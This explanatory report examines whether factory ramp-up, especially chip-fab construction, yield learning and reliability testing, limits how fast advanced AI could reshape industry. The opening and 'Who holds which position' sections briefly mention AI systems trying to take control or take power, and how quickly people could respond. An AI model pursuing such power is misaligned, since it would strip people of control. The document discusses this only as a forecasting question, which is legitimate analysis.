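# Does factory ramp-up set a hard floor on how fast AI could transform the physical world?

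## What the argument claims and how a factory reaches full output

Factory ramp-up is the period from a plant's first output to the point where it reaches its planned volume, quality and cost. It is the last stage of a process that also includes raising money, obtaining permits, building the plant and installing equipment. For the most complicated factories, the whole process takes years. Some researchers expect AI systems that outperform human experts to remake industry soon after they arrive. Sceptics answer that such systems would still need machines, chips and power stations that do not yet exist, and that the factories to make them take years to bring into production.

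The strong form of the sceptics' claim is that factories impose a hard floor, a minimum time that no amount of intelligence or money could shorten. A weaker form is that factories are slow at present for several reasons, some of which a builder with more knowledge, more money or fewer rules to follow could overcome. Which claim is right affects how fast an economy with very capable AI could grow, and how long people would have to respond if AI systems were trying to take control. Most of the discussion is about chip factories, partly because AI runs on chips and partly because few plants are harder to build.

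### From the decision to invest to full output

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In a talk covered by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, a firm that designs and builds fabs, said a large new one costs more than $20 billion. The building accounts for $4–6 billion of that. It holds about 2,000 machines, called tools, each with about 50 connections to power, water, gases and other services.

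The company first decides that demand will justify the expense, raises the money and chooses a site with enough water, electricity and skilled labour. It then designs the plant and applies for permits. Construction crews build the outer shell and fit out the cleanroom, a hall where filtered air protects the chips from dust. Technicians install the tools and put each one through qualification, the tests that a tool, process or product must pass before customers or regulators accept it.

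The first wafers enter the line only after this. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and typically takes about three months to finish, which is the line's cycle time. At first many of the chips fail. Engineers look for the causes, change the process and run more wafers, which raises the yield, the share of chips that work. Meanwhile, customers test samples for reliability. As the results improve, the company starts more wafers each month until the plant reaches its planned volume.

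The best evidence on timing covers the middle of the sequence, from the start of construction to the start of production. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a Georgetown University policy brief, VerWey (2021) examined 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. This stage took an average of 682 days across all the fabs and 918 days for American projects of the 2010s, excluding permits and other work before construction. Blaschitz's figures include permits and design and end at the first wafers. They are 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. Intel says in *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* that one of its own plants takes three to five years to complete.

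The table is a rough guide because the evidence for individual stages is much weaker. Supplyics's *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* gives a fairly full breakdown, but it is a vendor's page that cites no data. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, also a vendor's page, gives a shorter time for tool installation. The gap between Blaschitz's American total and VerWey's American average suggests about eight months for permits and design, although the two do not cover the same plants.

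| Stage | Typical duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and choice of site | Months to years | No standard figure; depends on demand and subsidies |
| Permits and design | About 8 months (US) | Difference between the Exyte and VerWey figures |
| Shell construction | 12–18 months | Supplyics |
| Cleanroom | 9–12 months | Supplyics |
| Tool installation and qualification | 6–15 months | iFactory for the low end, Supplyics for the high end |
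| First wafers through the line | About 3 months | Common figure for advanced chips |
| Yield learning and product qualification | Often 1–2 years for a new process | Rough industry experience; overlaps with the next stage |
| Rise to full volume | 6–12 months | Supplyics |

### Critical path and lead time

Adding up the rows would overstate the total time, because builders overlap the stages. They order tools before the walls are up and fit out one part of the cleanroom while work continues on another. The shortest shell and cleanroom times in the table add up to 21 months, which is already longer than the Taiwanese fab seems to have needed for everything up to its first wafers.

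A project's duration depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose that permits take 6 months and the shell and cleanroom another 24, so the hall is ready for tools in month 30. The company orders its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, in month 6. They arrive in month 24 and sit unused for 6 months until the hall is ready. If better planning cuts the work on the shell and cleanroom from 24 months to 12, the hall is ready in month 18, but the machines still arrive in month 24, so the project gains 6 months instead of 12. The critical path now runs through the machines, and building the hall even faster would save no more time. An estimate that AI could do some task ten times faster is therefore of little use for predicting the opening date unless we also know whether the task is on the critical path and which steps would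 determine the date once that task is shorter.

The example also shows why build time and lead time need to be treated separately. Build time is how long something takes to make once work starts, whereas lead time runs from order to delivery and so includes the wait in the supplier's queue. If the lithography machine takes 6 months to assemble and 18 months to arrive, 12 of those months are spent in the queue. A buyer who pays enough may go to the front, avoid most of that wait and finish its plant sooner. But the customers behind it then wait longer, and the supplier produces no more machines in total, at least until it expands.

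### Four kinds of delay

Each stage in the table mixes delays that have different causes and would respond to different remedies. Four kinds cover most of them.

The most obvious candidates for a hard floor are physical time constants, which are the times that physical processes take, such as concrete gaining strength, a film growing on a wafer, or a component wearing out under test. But a time constant usually applies only to a particular method. Engineers conventionally rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but a builder can use a faster-setting mix or a steel frame. To establish a hard floor, one would have to show that every workable method takes about as long.

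Most yield learning is necessary because nobody can yet calculate in advance how hundreds of process steps will interact. Engineers have to run wafers and examine the results. Greater intelligence might extract more information from each trial and so reduce the number needed. It is harder to say whether it could eliminate trials entirely, and this is probably the most important question for the hard-floor claim.

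Queues form for any scarce input, including lithography machines, crews that have installed such machines before, and grid connections. They also form inside the plant, where a wafer spends much of its three months waiting for a free tool. The remaining kind of delay comes from rules and choices, such as permit reviews, building sites that close at night, and investors who prefer to wait. Semiconductor Engineering, in *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, reports that shells can stand unused through a downturn because equipment accounts for so much of the cost.

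Physical limits such as the time concrete takes to set are the same in Taiwan and Arizona, so they cannot explain the gap of about 18 months between Blaschitz's American and Taiwanese cases. Blaschitz stresses experience, saying that Taiwanese builders do this work every day and so can use drawings that leave out about half the detail a Western crew would need. TrendForce, reporting the same comparison, points to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction in the United States. VerWey's data also suggest that physical limits don't account for long American builds, as the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Larger and more complex plants may explain part of that increase, but the Chinese average fell over the last of those decades. Today's American durations are therefore a poor estimate of the minimum, though this evidence doesn't establish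 how far below 20 months a builder could go.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that factories limit the speed of AI-driven change may mean one of three things. A single-plant floor is a minimum time before one new plant produces at volume. A growth floor is a minimum doubling time for total output. A transformation floor is a minimum time before the world looks radically different. Writers often defend the single-plant floor and then draw conclusions about growth or transformation that require further premises.

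To see why, suppose every plant takes exactly three years and nothing can change this. A country with ten plants starts one more each month. For three years output stays flat. Then a plant opens every month, and within ten months the country has twenty. If the number of new starts doubles every year, output will eventually double every year too, even though each plant still takes three years.

If new plants take three years to start producing, an economy that doubles yearly must always have seven times its working capacity under construction, because it will be eight times as large in three years. With a one-year delay, it would need only as much under construction as it has in operation. A long delay for each plant therefore makes fast growth harder, and perhaps impossible if the economy lacks the necessary machines and materials. Output can also rise without new plants. A fab that improves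 its yield from 50 to 90 per cent gets 80 per cent more working chips from the same number of wafers.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that growth could start slowly and later become very fast. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in well under two years, even allowing for construction lags, the delays between committing resources to new capital and getting output from it. But he expects today's economy to need several years for its first doubling because it starts with very few robots.

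Transformation is tied even more loosely to factory building. It could come before any boom in factory building if AI had its largest effects through software or existing plants, or long after the new factories were ready if people and institutions were slow to use what those factories made.

### Who holds which position

The sceptical case from chip manufacturing is that even if AI systems did all the desk work in a fab many times faster than people, output would grow only somewhat faster than today, because wafers must still pass through the line and suppliers must still assemble the machines. The journalist Timothy B. Lee also takes the sceptical side, in a dispute with the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra over whether AI systems could take power without an industry of their own.

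On the other side, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe an "industrial explosion" that starts with AI directing human workers and proceeds to robots that build more robots. Binder's argument is mainly about growth. Cotra goes further and makes a claim about transformation. In a passage quoted by the research institute Epoch AI in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), she writes that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but objects that almost nobody has estimated how hard any particular technology would be for such systems to build. Without these estimates, confident timelines on both sides are weaker, because a figure for chip fabs does not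 apply to every other technology an AI might want.

### Slow diffusion is a different argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect change to be slow, but for reasons that have little to do with construction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two computer scientists predict that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. In slides for a talk on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists the speed limits at each stage, including the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, the time users need to learn, and changes to organisations, laws and norms.

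His historical example comes from factories. Electric motors were available for decades before most manufacturers got the full benefit, because they were slow to reorganise their plants around many small motors instead of one large engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident cost. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI now writes most of the code in software engineering, but that writing code is perhaps a third of the job. He said that deciding what to build and taking responsibility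 for what the customer receives have expanded to fill the time saved.

That example involves no construction or chipmaking, which is what separates the two arguments. If AI could get a fab running in a month, the factory argument would fail, but Narayanan and Kapoor's would be largely unaffected. A company run by AI on its own land with its own robots might avoid much of the slow work of persuading others to adopt new methods, but it would still have to wait for its wafers to be made.

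Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim a hard floor. Most of the limits they describe are rules and choices, though some come from missing knowledge that AI has to learn on the job, as self-driving cars did. They write that many limits should remain external to AI systems, and they allow that human decisions could produce very different futures, including the rapid one in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Narayanan has since described the human bottleneck in AI research as a good thing because it keeps people in control, but a limit that people must choose to maintain is less certain to hold than one set by chemistry.

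*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow diffusion of advanced AI and the existence of strict speed limits. Binder argues that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and that if one country forbade automated industry, another would profit from allowing it. He thinks diffusion would delay the explosion by a few years at most. That is a fair answer to anyone who believes diffusion could prevent the explosion altogether, but a weaker one on timing, since a few years may be most of what the two sides disagree about.

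Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says the framework holds unless and until such a discontinuity occurs. He adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

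## Why raising yield takes repeated rounds of production

Yield learning is the sceptics' best argument for a hard floor, because engineers cannot yet do it without running wafers. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, use "learning" to mean closing the gap between the process in the written recipe and the process as it runs at large volume. How long this takes depends on how many rounds of learning the plant needs and how long each round lasts, and AI would affect these two factors very differently.

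### One learning round

Suppose tests on a batch of finished wafers show that the same block of memory fails on many of the chips. Engineers first map the failures on each wafer. A ring near the edge suggests uneven etching or polishing, a streak suggests a scratch, and a random scatter suggests dust. They also check which machines processed each wafer. If most of the bad wafers went through one etching chamber out of twenty, they suspect that chamber.

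Next they cut open a few failed chips and examine them under an electron microscope. They might find that a metal plug meant to connect two layers stops just short of the lower one. The etching step may have ended too early, the film may have been too thick, or a cleaning step may have left residue in the hole. The engineers pick the most likely cause and lengthen the etch by a few seconds on half of a new batch, leaving the other half unchanged. About three months later they learn whether they were right. If the longer etch fixed the plugs but damaged the layer underneath, they have a new fault to trace.

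The plant keeps running while engineers wait for results. New wafers start every day, and engineers work on many faults at once, so the rounds for different faults overlap. The wait delays the ramp only where one change depends on the result of another, which is the critical-path problem on a smaller scale.

### Faults that appear late

Machines inspect the wafers for particles and misprinted patterns all along the line, so engineers catch many faults within days. Others get past these checks. Factories build a chip's transistors before the wiring that connects them, and most circuits cannot carry a current until some of that wiring is in place. A bad contact can therefore lie under new layers for weeks before any electrical test could find it. Some faults also appear only after a later step. A film under slightly too much stress may look sound at first, then peel a hundred steps later when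 a furnace heats the wafer or a polishing pad presses on it.

A plant may have to process thousands of wafers to find a rare fault. If a worn valve sheds particles onto one wafer in 1,000, a trial of 100 wafers has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one. The plant would have to run about 3,000 wafers to have a 95 per cent chance. Other faults come from wear and from variation between machines. Residue builds up in a chamber over thousands of wafers, and a recipe that works on one machine may fail on another of the same model.

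Production volume itself therefore matters. In a 2025 presentation covered in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that production volume and product variety are the main factors that speed up defect reduction. Variety helps because each chip design uses different patterns, and a new one may expose a weakness that earlier designs did not.

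This limits what better analysis can do. Data from 100 clean wafers contains no trace of the valve problem for an AI system to analyse. The system might still identify the valve as a possible fault using information about similar machines, but predicting a fault is harder than diagnosing one that has already occurred.

### From defects to yield

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. A chip with area A, on a wafer with D defects per unit area, has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none at all, and so the yield Y, is

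Y = exp(−A × D)

Engineers call this the Poisson formula, after the statistical distribution for counts of independent random events. At 0.5 defects per cm², a chip of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI processor, has four defects on average, and about 2 per cent of such chips work. At 0.1 defects per cm², 45 per cent work. A chip of 1 cm² would yield 61 per cent at the higher defect density and 90 per cent at the lower, so a process can be good enough for phone chips long before it is good enough for large AI chips.

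The target of 0.1 is realistic. TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range for mature processes. The other inputs to the following example are illustrative.

Suppose each learning round removes 20 per cent of the remaining defects. Seven rounds leave the defect density slightly above 0.1, so the plant needs eight. If each round takes 90 days of production and 30 days of analysis, the total is 960 days. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would cut this by a quarter, to 720 days. Now suppose it also diagnosed faults better, so that each round removed half of the remaining defects. The plant would then need only three rounds, which would take 270 days.

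| Defects removed per round | Time for analysis | Rounds needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 days | 8 | 960 days |
| 20% | None | 8 | 720 days |
| 50% | 30 days | 3 | 360 days |
| 50% | None | 3 | 270 days |

Better diagnosis at the old speed takes 360 days, compared with 720 for ordinary diagnosis done instantly. Intelligence can save more time by reducing the number of rounds than by shortening each one. Sceptics who picture AI as today's engineers working ten times faster are therefore assuming the kind of improvement that helps least.

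The optimists still have to justify the 50 per cent, and the example favours them by assuming that every round removes the same fraction of defects. Engineers tend to fix the easy faults first, so progress may slow as the remaining ones get harder to find. The formula also ignores that real defects often cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than it predicts, and that a design mistake can ruin every chip however clean the process is.

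### Shorter rounds

The 90 days of production can also be shortened. To test the metal plug in the earlier case, engineers can build only the two layers and the plug between them on blank wafers, then measure the electrical resistance. This partial run takes days or a few weeks, but it leaves out the other steps, so engineers can't see how those steps interact with the change.

Engineers also get early results from wafers that go through the whole process. They place small test circuits in the strips between the chips, where a saw later cuts the wafer apart, and measure them as soon as the first wiring is in place. Even before any electrical test, inspection may show that a fix has lowered the defect density. 3DTested's *The panther stalks*, a trade article, explains that chipmakers then use the new density in a standard yield model to calculate the expected yield, three or four months before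 the wafers are finished. The projection can be wrong if the fix caused a fault that inspection cannot detect, but it lets engineers make the next change without waiting for the finished wafers.

The quickest way to shorten a full run is to move the batch to the front of every queue. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps that average 40 minutes each. Processing takes 28 days, so a wafer that takes 90 days to finish spends 62 of them waiting. Priority could eliminate most of that wait. Even the 28 days include some waiting, because fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25 and many tools handle one wafer at a time. If each round took 28 days and analysis were instant, the eight-round case would fall from 720 days to 224 and the three-round case from 270 to 84.

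A plant can do this for only a few batches, since each one delays the rest and some tools must sit idle until it arrives. A few batches are enough to test a fix, but they don't help with faults that show up only in thousands of wafers. Ordinary management can also reduce cycle time across a whole plant. In its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the second quarter, Intel credited better cycle times, along with higher yields and more wafer starts, for factory output above its targets.

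The hard floor on the time needed to raise yield is therefore the time it takes to process a wafer multiplied by the minimum number of sequential rounds, plus the time rare faults take to appear. Processing a wafer takes weeks, but nobody has established the minimum number of rounds for a new manufacturing process.

### What the classic studies found

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that learning in chipmaking came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Early research on manufacturing had often assumed that costs fell simply because a plant had made more units. They also found that new processes disrupted learning on existing ones, because scarce engineers were pulled away to debug the new ones. This part of the delay comes from a shortage of engineers' time, and AI that could do their analysis would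 reduce it more easily than any other part.

Some of the knowledge is also specific to the site where engineers developed the process, and a company loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another plant. Hatch and Mowery found that companies introduced new technologies more successfully when they had dedicated development facilities, kept development close to manufacturing, and used the same equipment in both. TSMC still keeps development and early manufacturing close together. In remarks quoted by the semiconductor news site SemiWiki, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, says the company starts its newest process in Taiwan because a fast ramp needs tight integration with research and development.

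Commercial pressure slows learning too. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models ramp-up as a choice between using the plant's capacity for experiments or for products. Prices are high at the start, so experiments cost the most in lost sales just when their lessons are most valuable. Running the line faster also produces more defects. Past ramp-ups were therefore compromises between learning and revenue, and are a poor guide to how fast a plant could learn if its owner cared only about speed.

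Progress is also slow because engineers want to improve the recipe while they are still learning to run it, and a change can make some of their earlier lessons obsolete. In the 2003 version of their paper, Terwiesch and Xu show that a company may do best to postpone changes when it starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand is growing steeply and the product's life will be short. Most of those conditions would probably hold in a rushed build-up of AI hardware. An AI system that proposed a hundred improvements a day would not help much unless it could also predict how they would interact.

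### Recent ramps at TSMC, Intel and Samsung

Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, so outsiders have to infer how recent ramps went from relative curves, company remarks and leaks. TSMC's chart of defect density, as Tom's Hardware describes it, runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density drops sharply over that period on all of the company's recent processes. The curve for N2, its 2-nanometre process, is close to that of its 3-nanometre predecessor, even though N2 uses a new type of transistor. The chart has no absolute values, so outsiders can't convert it into yields.

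The similarity of the curves partly supports the sceptics, because several generations of better inspection tools and software have not eliminated the learning period. But each generation of chips has also been harder to make, so the tools may have improved learning a great deal, but only enough to offset the added difficulty. An AI that improved faster than processes became more complex would shorten the learning period.

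TSMC's N2 process went into mass production in the last quarter of 2025. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), the company says N2's yield has risen faster than that of its 3-nanometre process, and it planned to start the ramp at five 2-nanometre fabs during 2026. Even so, N2 made up only 3 per cent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's inventory grew by a week, to 87 days, mainly because of the N2 ramp. These figures depend on production time and the number of tools available as well as yield, but they show how little even a successful ramp produces in its first half-year.

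On the same call, Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology like A14 (the company's next major process), build the capacity and ramp it up, and that "there are no shortcuts". The figure includes years of research that a company copying an existing process could partly skip. TSMC also has an interest in persuading customers that newcomers can't catch up quickly.

Wei also reported a yield of close to 90 per cent on a 256-megabit test memory made with A14, although volume production will not begin until 2028. The yield formula helps explain how a test chip can have such a high yield so long before volume production. If the test memory had an area of 0.1 cm², a size chosen only for illustration, a 90 per cent yield would imply about one defect per cm². An 8 cm² processor at that density would have a yield of about 0.02 per cent. Leaked yields, such as the 60 per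 cent for early N2 trial runs in PhoneArena's *TSMC's test run of 2nm chips results in a yield just short*, are likewise hard to interpret without the size of the chip.

Intel's 18A process had a much rougher start. Particle News' *Intel's 18A process suffers sub-10% yields on Panther Lake chips* relays reports that only 5 to 10 per cent of the first processors worked, a figure that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, disputed. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, later called the yields he inherited "pretty bad", according to the Taiwanese technology blog 電腦王阿達. He brought in PDF Solutions and KLA, which specialise in yield and inspection. By the end of the year, Intel's head of investor relations, John Pitzer, was telling a conference that progress had been erratic but was now predictable. HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows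 Strength* quotes him as saying that Intel's yield was now improving by about 7 per cent a month, which he said was the industry average for a new ramp.

It is unclear whether he meant 7 percentage points or 7 per cent of the current yield. 3DTested assumes he meant percentage points and calculates that a rise from 25 to 85 per cent would take about nine months. If he meant 7 per cent of the current yield, it would take about eighteen months.

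Intel's later statements point to a ramp of one to two years. Zinsner said in October 2025 that yields would reach the company's cost target by the end of 2026 and industry standards in 2027, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind*. In its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter, Intel said yields were ahead of its internal projections but 18A was still early in its ramp. In July it reported that 18A output had risen by more than half in a quarter and that the cost of its main Panther Lake chip had fallen by about half since January. TechSpot cites an outside estimate, by the research firm BlueFin, that the defect density is already near 0.1 per cm², which would put 18A months ahead of Zinsner's schedule.

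Better yields and production cycles had lowered Intel's wafer costs by the third quarter, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026). The manufacturing division still lost $1.85 billion, down from $2.32 billion a year earlier. Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026) adds that the savings were reaching individual products and the manufacturing business at different speeds. A process can therefore yield well enough to sell chips long before the factory makes money.

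Intel's progress on yield went from erratic to steady during 2025, once it reorganised the work and hired outside specialists. The process stayed the same and the cycle time barely changed, which fits the view that diagnosis matters more than the time wafers take. However, this is only one company's account, and yields usually improve as a process matures.

Samsung's record suggests that a bad ramp can last for years. Samsung began production on its 5-nanometre process in 2020. SemiWiki mentions reports that the company has fixed the yield problems on that process and the later 4-nanometre one, though the fix may have come well before the reports. Press figures for yield on its 2-nanometre process come from unnamed sources and vary too much to show how yield has changed over time.

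### Batteries as a contrast

Rounds of production are shorter in battery plants than in chip fabs, so engineers can try many more changes in a year. A lithium-ion cell takes weeks to make, and much of that time goes to its first charge and to storage, when the maker watches for cells that lose voltage. Yet the Swedish company Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025 after about three years of production, during which its first large plant never came close to planned output. Money and management were part of its trouble, so the case is weak evidence about the minimum time for a battery ramp. It does show that short production cycles don't guarantee a fast ramp, and that a plant also needs people or systems that can work out why cells fail.

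### AI in defect analysis

Fabs already use AI for some of this work. According to SemiWiki, TSMC uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings and data analytics to reduce the time its tools stand idle. These examples don't show how much the software helps. Measuring that would require comparing the number of rounds needed in similar ramps with and without it, and chipmakers keep that data private. Intel's recovery is only weak evidence. Its yields rose at about what Pitzer called the industry average, so any AI tools it used did not make the ramp obviously faster than earlier ones.

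More capable systems could do better by checking each new fault against every earlier one, or by choosing the next test to rule out as many causes as possible. But the available data would often limit them. Sensors don't record everything that happens inside a tool, and cutting a chip open destroys it, so engineers examine only a small sample. If a thick film and a short etch look the same in the data, analysis can't tell them apart, and someone has to take a new measurement or run another batch.

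## Qualification and reliability testing

A chip that works when it leaves the factory may still fail a year later, and tests on the finished wafer may not detect the problem. Customers therefore want evidence that a new chip will keep working. The main life test for chips takes only about six weeks, and much of that time is due to convention. Sceptics still count such testing among the delays that no amount of intelligence can remove, because some failures take time to happen. The waits for some other products are longer and harder to avoid.

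### Failures that take time to appear

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the failure rate of most products changes with age. The rate starts high and falls over several weeks to a few months as units with hidden flaws fail. It then stays roughly constant for most of the product's life, and finally rises as materials wear out. Engineers call the graph of this rate the bathtub curve because of its shape.

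Wear-out is the hardest kind of failure to test for quickly. In electromigration, for example, the current in a chip slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks. Inspecting a new wire doesn't help, because the damage hasn't started. Engineers can predict the wire's life only if they know how fast the metal moves, which they learn by ageing similar wires.

### The 1,000-hour life test

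JEDEC, the trade body that sets standards for the chip industry, specifies a life test in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018; newer edition 2022). The test normally uses 77 chips from each of three production lots. The maker runs them for 1,000 hours at 125°C or more and at their maximum rated voltage, and none may fail. The chips must come from the plant and process that will make the product, so the test cannot start until that plant has finished some wafers.

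Heat shortens the test because it speeds up chemical reactions and the movement of atoms. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, AF, which is how many times faster a chip ages on test than in use:

AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy, the barrier that the reaction or the moving atoms must overcome, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that runs at 55°C (328 K) and a test at 125°C (398 K), Ea / k is about 8,120 and the difference in brackets is about 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. The 1,000 hours of testing are therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or about nine years.

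The length of use that a test represents depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. At 0.4 eV, JEDEC calculates an acceleration factor of about 12, so a 1,000-hour test covers 1.4 years. The chip's operating temperature matters as much. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, the chipmaker Analog Devices' guide to its own figures, gives factors of 77 for 125°C and 8 for 85°C, both relative to 55°C. A chip that normally runs at 85°C therefore ages only about ten times faster in a 125°C test, and 1,000 hours cover little more than a year. Processors in a busy data centre may run closer to 85°C than to 55°C.

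The sample is also small. If none of the 231 chips fails, the maker can be 90 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of such chips would fail the same test. JEDEC cautions that passing does not necessarily prove the product will last as long as a given use requires. For a new process, it expects makers to have separate data on each important wear-out mechanism.

### Where the calculation fails

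The formula is valid only if heat causes the same failures as ordinary use, but sooner. But steady heat has little effect on some failures. When a chip warms up and cools down, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, and after enough repetitions the joints between them can crack. One version of JEDEC's separate test for this takes chips from −55°C to 125°C and back 700 times, which lasts about two weeks at two cycles an hour. Another 1,000-hour test runs chips at low temperature to look for damage from fast-moving electrons, because that damage can be worse when a chip is cool.

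Too much heat can also create failures that would never occur in use, or hide ones that would. JEDEC warns that very hot storage tests can open voids where two metals meet. Above 180°C they can also suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress moves metal atoms and leaves gaps in a wire. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a test of light-emitting diodes at several temperatures and currents. The harshest combination caused a new kind of failure, and the engineers' first model, which included those results, predicted physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

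Engineers can safely accelerate a test more when they understand the failure mechanism well. Escobar and Meeker cite a warning from R. A. Evans that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, even the usual factor of 78 is suspect. Yet NIST gives factors of several hundred to several thousand for electromigration, which engineers know from earlier tests. A large factor is credible for one well-studied mechanism, but much less so for an unfamiliar material or for a whole product, in which each kind of failure speeds up at its own rate. An AI system that designed radically new chips would therefore have less past testing to rely on.

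Where engineers understand a failure, they have already replaced long tests with short ones. To check for corrosion, a maker can keep chips at 85°C and 85 per cent humidity for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), or use harsher conditions for less time. According to JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, 96 hours (four days) at 130°C and the same humidity are equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85°C for parts that absorb moisture quickly.

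A maker can also age some products faster by using them more often than customers would. In Escobar and Meeker's example, a washing-machine bearing typically lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week, but about 10 months at 16 loads a day. This method doesn't speed up testing for AI chips that already run around the clock, or for robots that work three shifts.

### Trading units for hours

If chips fail at a constant rate, as in the flat part of the bathtub curve, a maker can shorten a test by running more of them. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours without a failure, a total of T = 1,000,000 chip-hours. If the mean time between failures is M, the chance of seeing no failures is exp(−T/M). That chance is 10 per cent when M is T/2.303, or about 434,000 hours. A lower M would make zero failures even less likely, so the maker can be 90 per cent confident that M is at least 434,000 hours. The result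 depends only on total chip-hours, so 2,000 chips running for 500 hours without a failure would give the same confidence.

The figure of 434,000 hours, or about 50 years, means that at most about 2 per cent of the chips in service would fail each year while the failure rate stayed constant. It doesn't mean that a chip will last that long.

Factories can also approve new machines faster by testing more of them at once. In an example from NIST, a buyer wants 80 per cent confidence that a tool runs for an average of 400 hours between failures. A test that allows one failure takes about 1,200 hours with one tool, but four similar tools running together would need only 300 hours each. JEDEC also accepts testing more units for less time for soft errors, in which a stray particle flips a stored bit without damaging the chip. One version of the test requires a million device-hours or ten errors,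 and 10,000 chips would reach a million device-hours in about four days.

Testing more parts for less time does not work for wear-out failures, because parts become more likely to fail as they age. NIST uses the example of a car fuel pump that wears out gradually, so that about 30 per cent of pumps fail within 4,000 hours. A maker that tested 100 pumps for 4,000 hours would expect 30 failures. If it tested 1,000 pumps for 400 hours, it would expect only 11, although the total pump-hours would be the same. If it then assumed a constant failure rate, it would predict that about 11 per cent of pumps fail within 4,000 hours, roughly a third of the true figure. For a part that wears out more suddenly, the short test might produce no failures.

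A maker could correct for this if it knew how the failure rate rises with age, but it usually learns that from failures. NIST says that estimates are usually reasonable with at least ten failures and often very inaccurate with fewer than five. Engineers can sometimes measure gradual decline instead. In the test of light-emitting diodes, a diode counted as failed when it dimmed to 60 per cent of its original brightness. None had dimmed that far, so the engineers projected when each one would. AI might extend this method to smaller signs of damage, but predicting lifetimes by computer still requires measurements of how real parts age.

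### Requirements for cars, aircraft and medicines

JEDEC's standard mainly covers chips in commercial and industrial equipment. Cars, aircraft and medicines have their own rules, which require different amounts of calendar time.

| Product | Test | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips | JEDEC life test, 231 chips | 1,000 hours |
| Chips for cars | AEC-Q100 life test, 231 chips | 1,000 hours |
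| New jet engine | US endurance test | 150 hours of running |
| Airliner structure | US full-scale fatigue test | No fixed time; can take years |
| Medicine in storage | International stability guideline, three batches | 12 months by the time of application |
| Medicine for long-term use | International safety guideline, about 100 patients | 12 months of treatment |

AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard for chips, uses the same basic life test as JEDEC's standard. It sets the test temperature according to where the chip will sit, up to 150°C for the hottest places, and calls for 2,400 chips in a separate test for early failures. Much of the extra caution is therefore in harsher conditions and larger samples, which don't necessarily delay the product.

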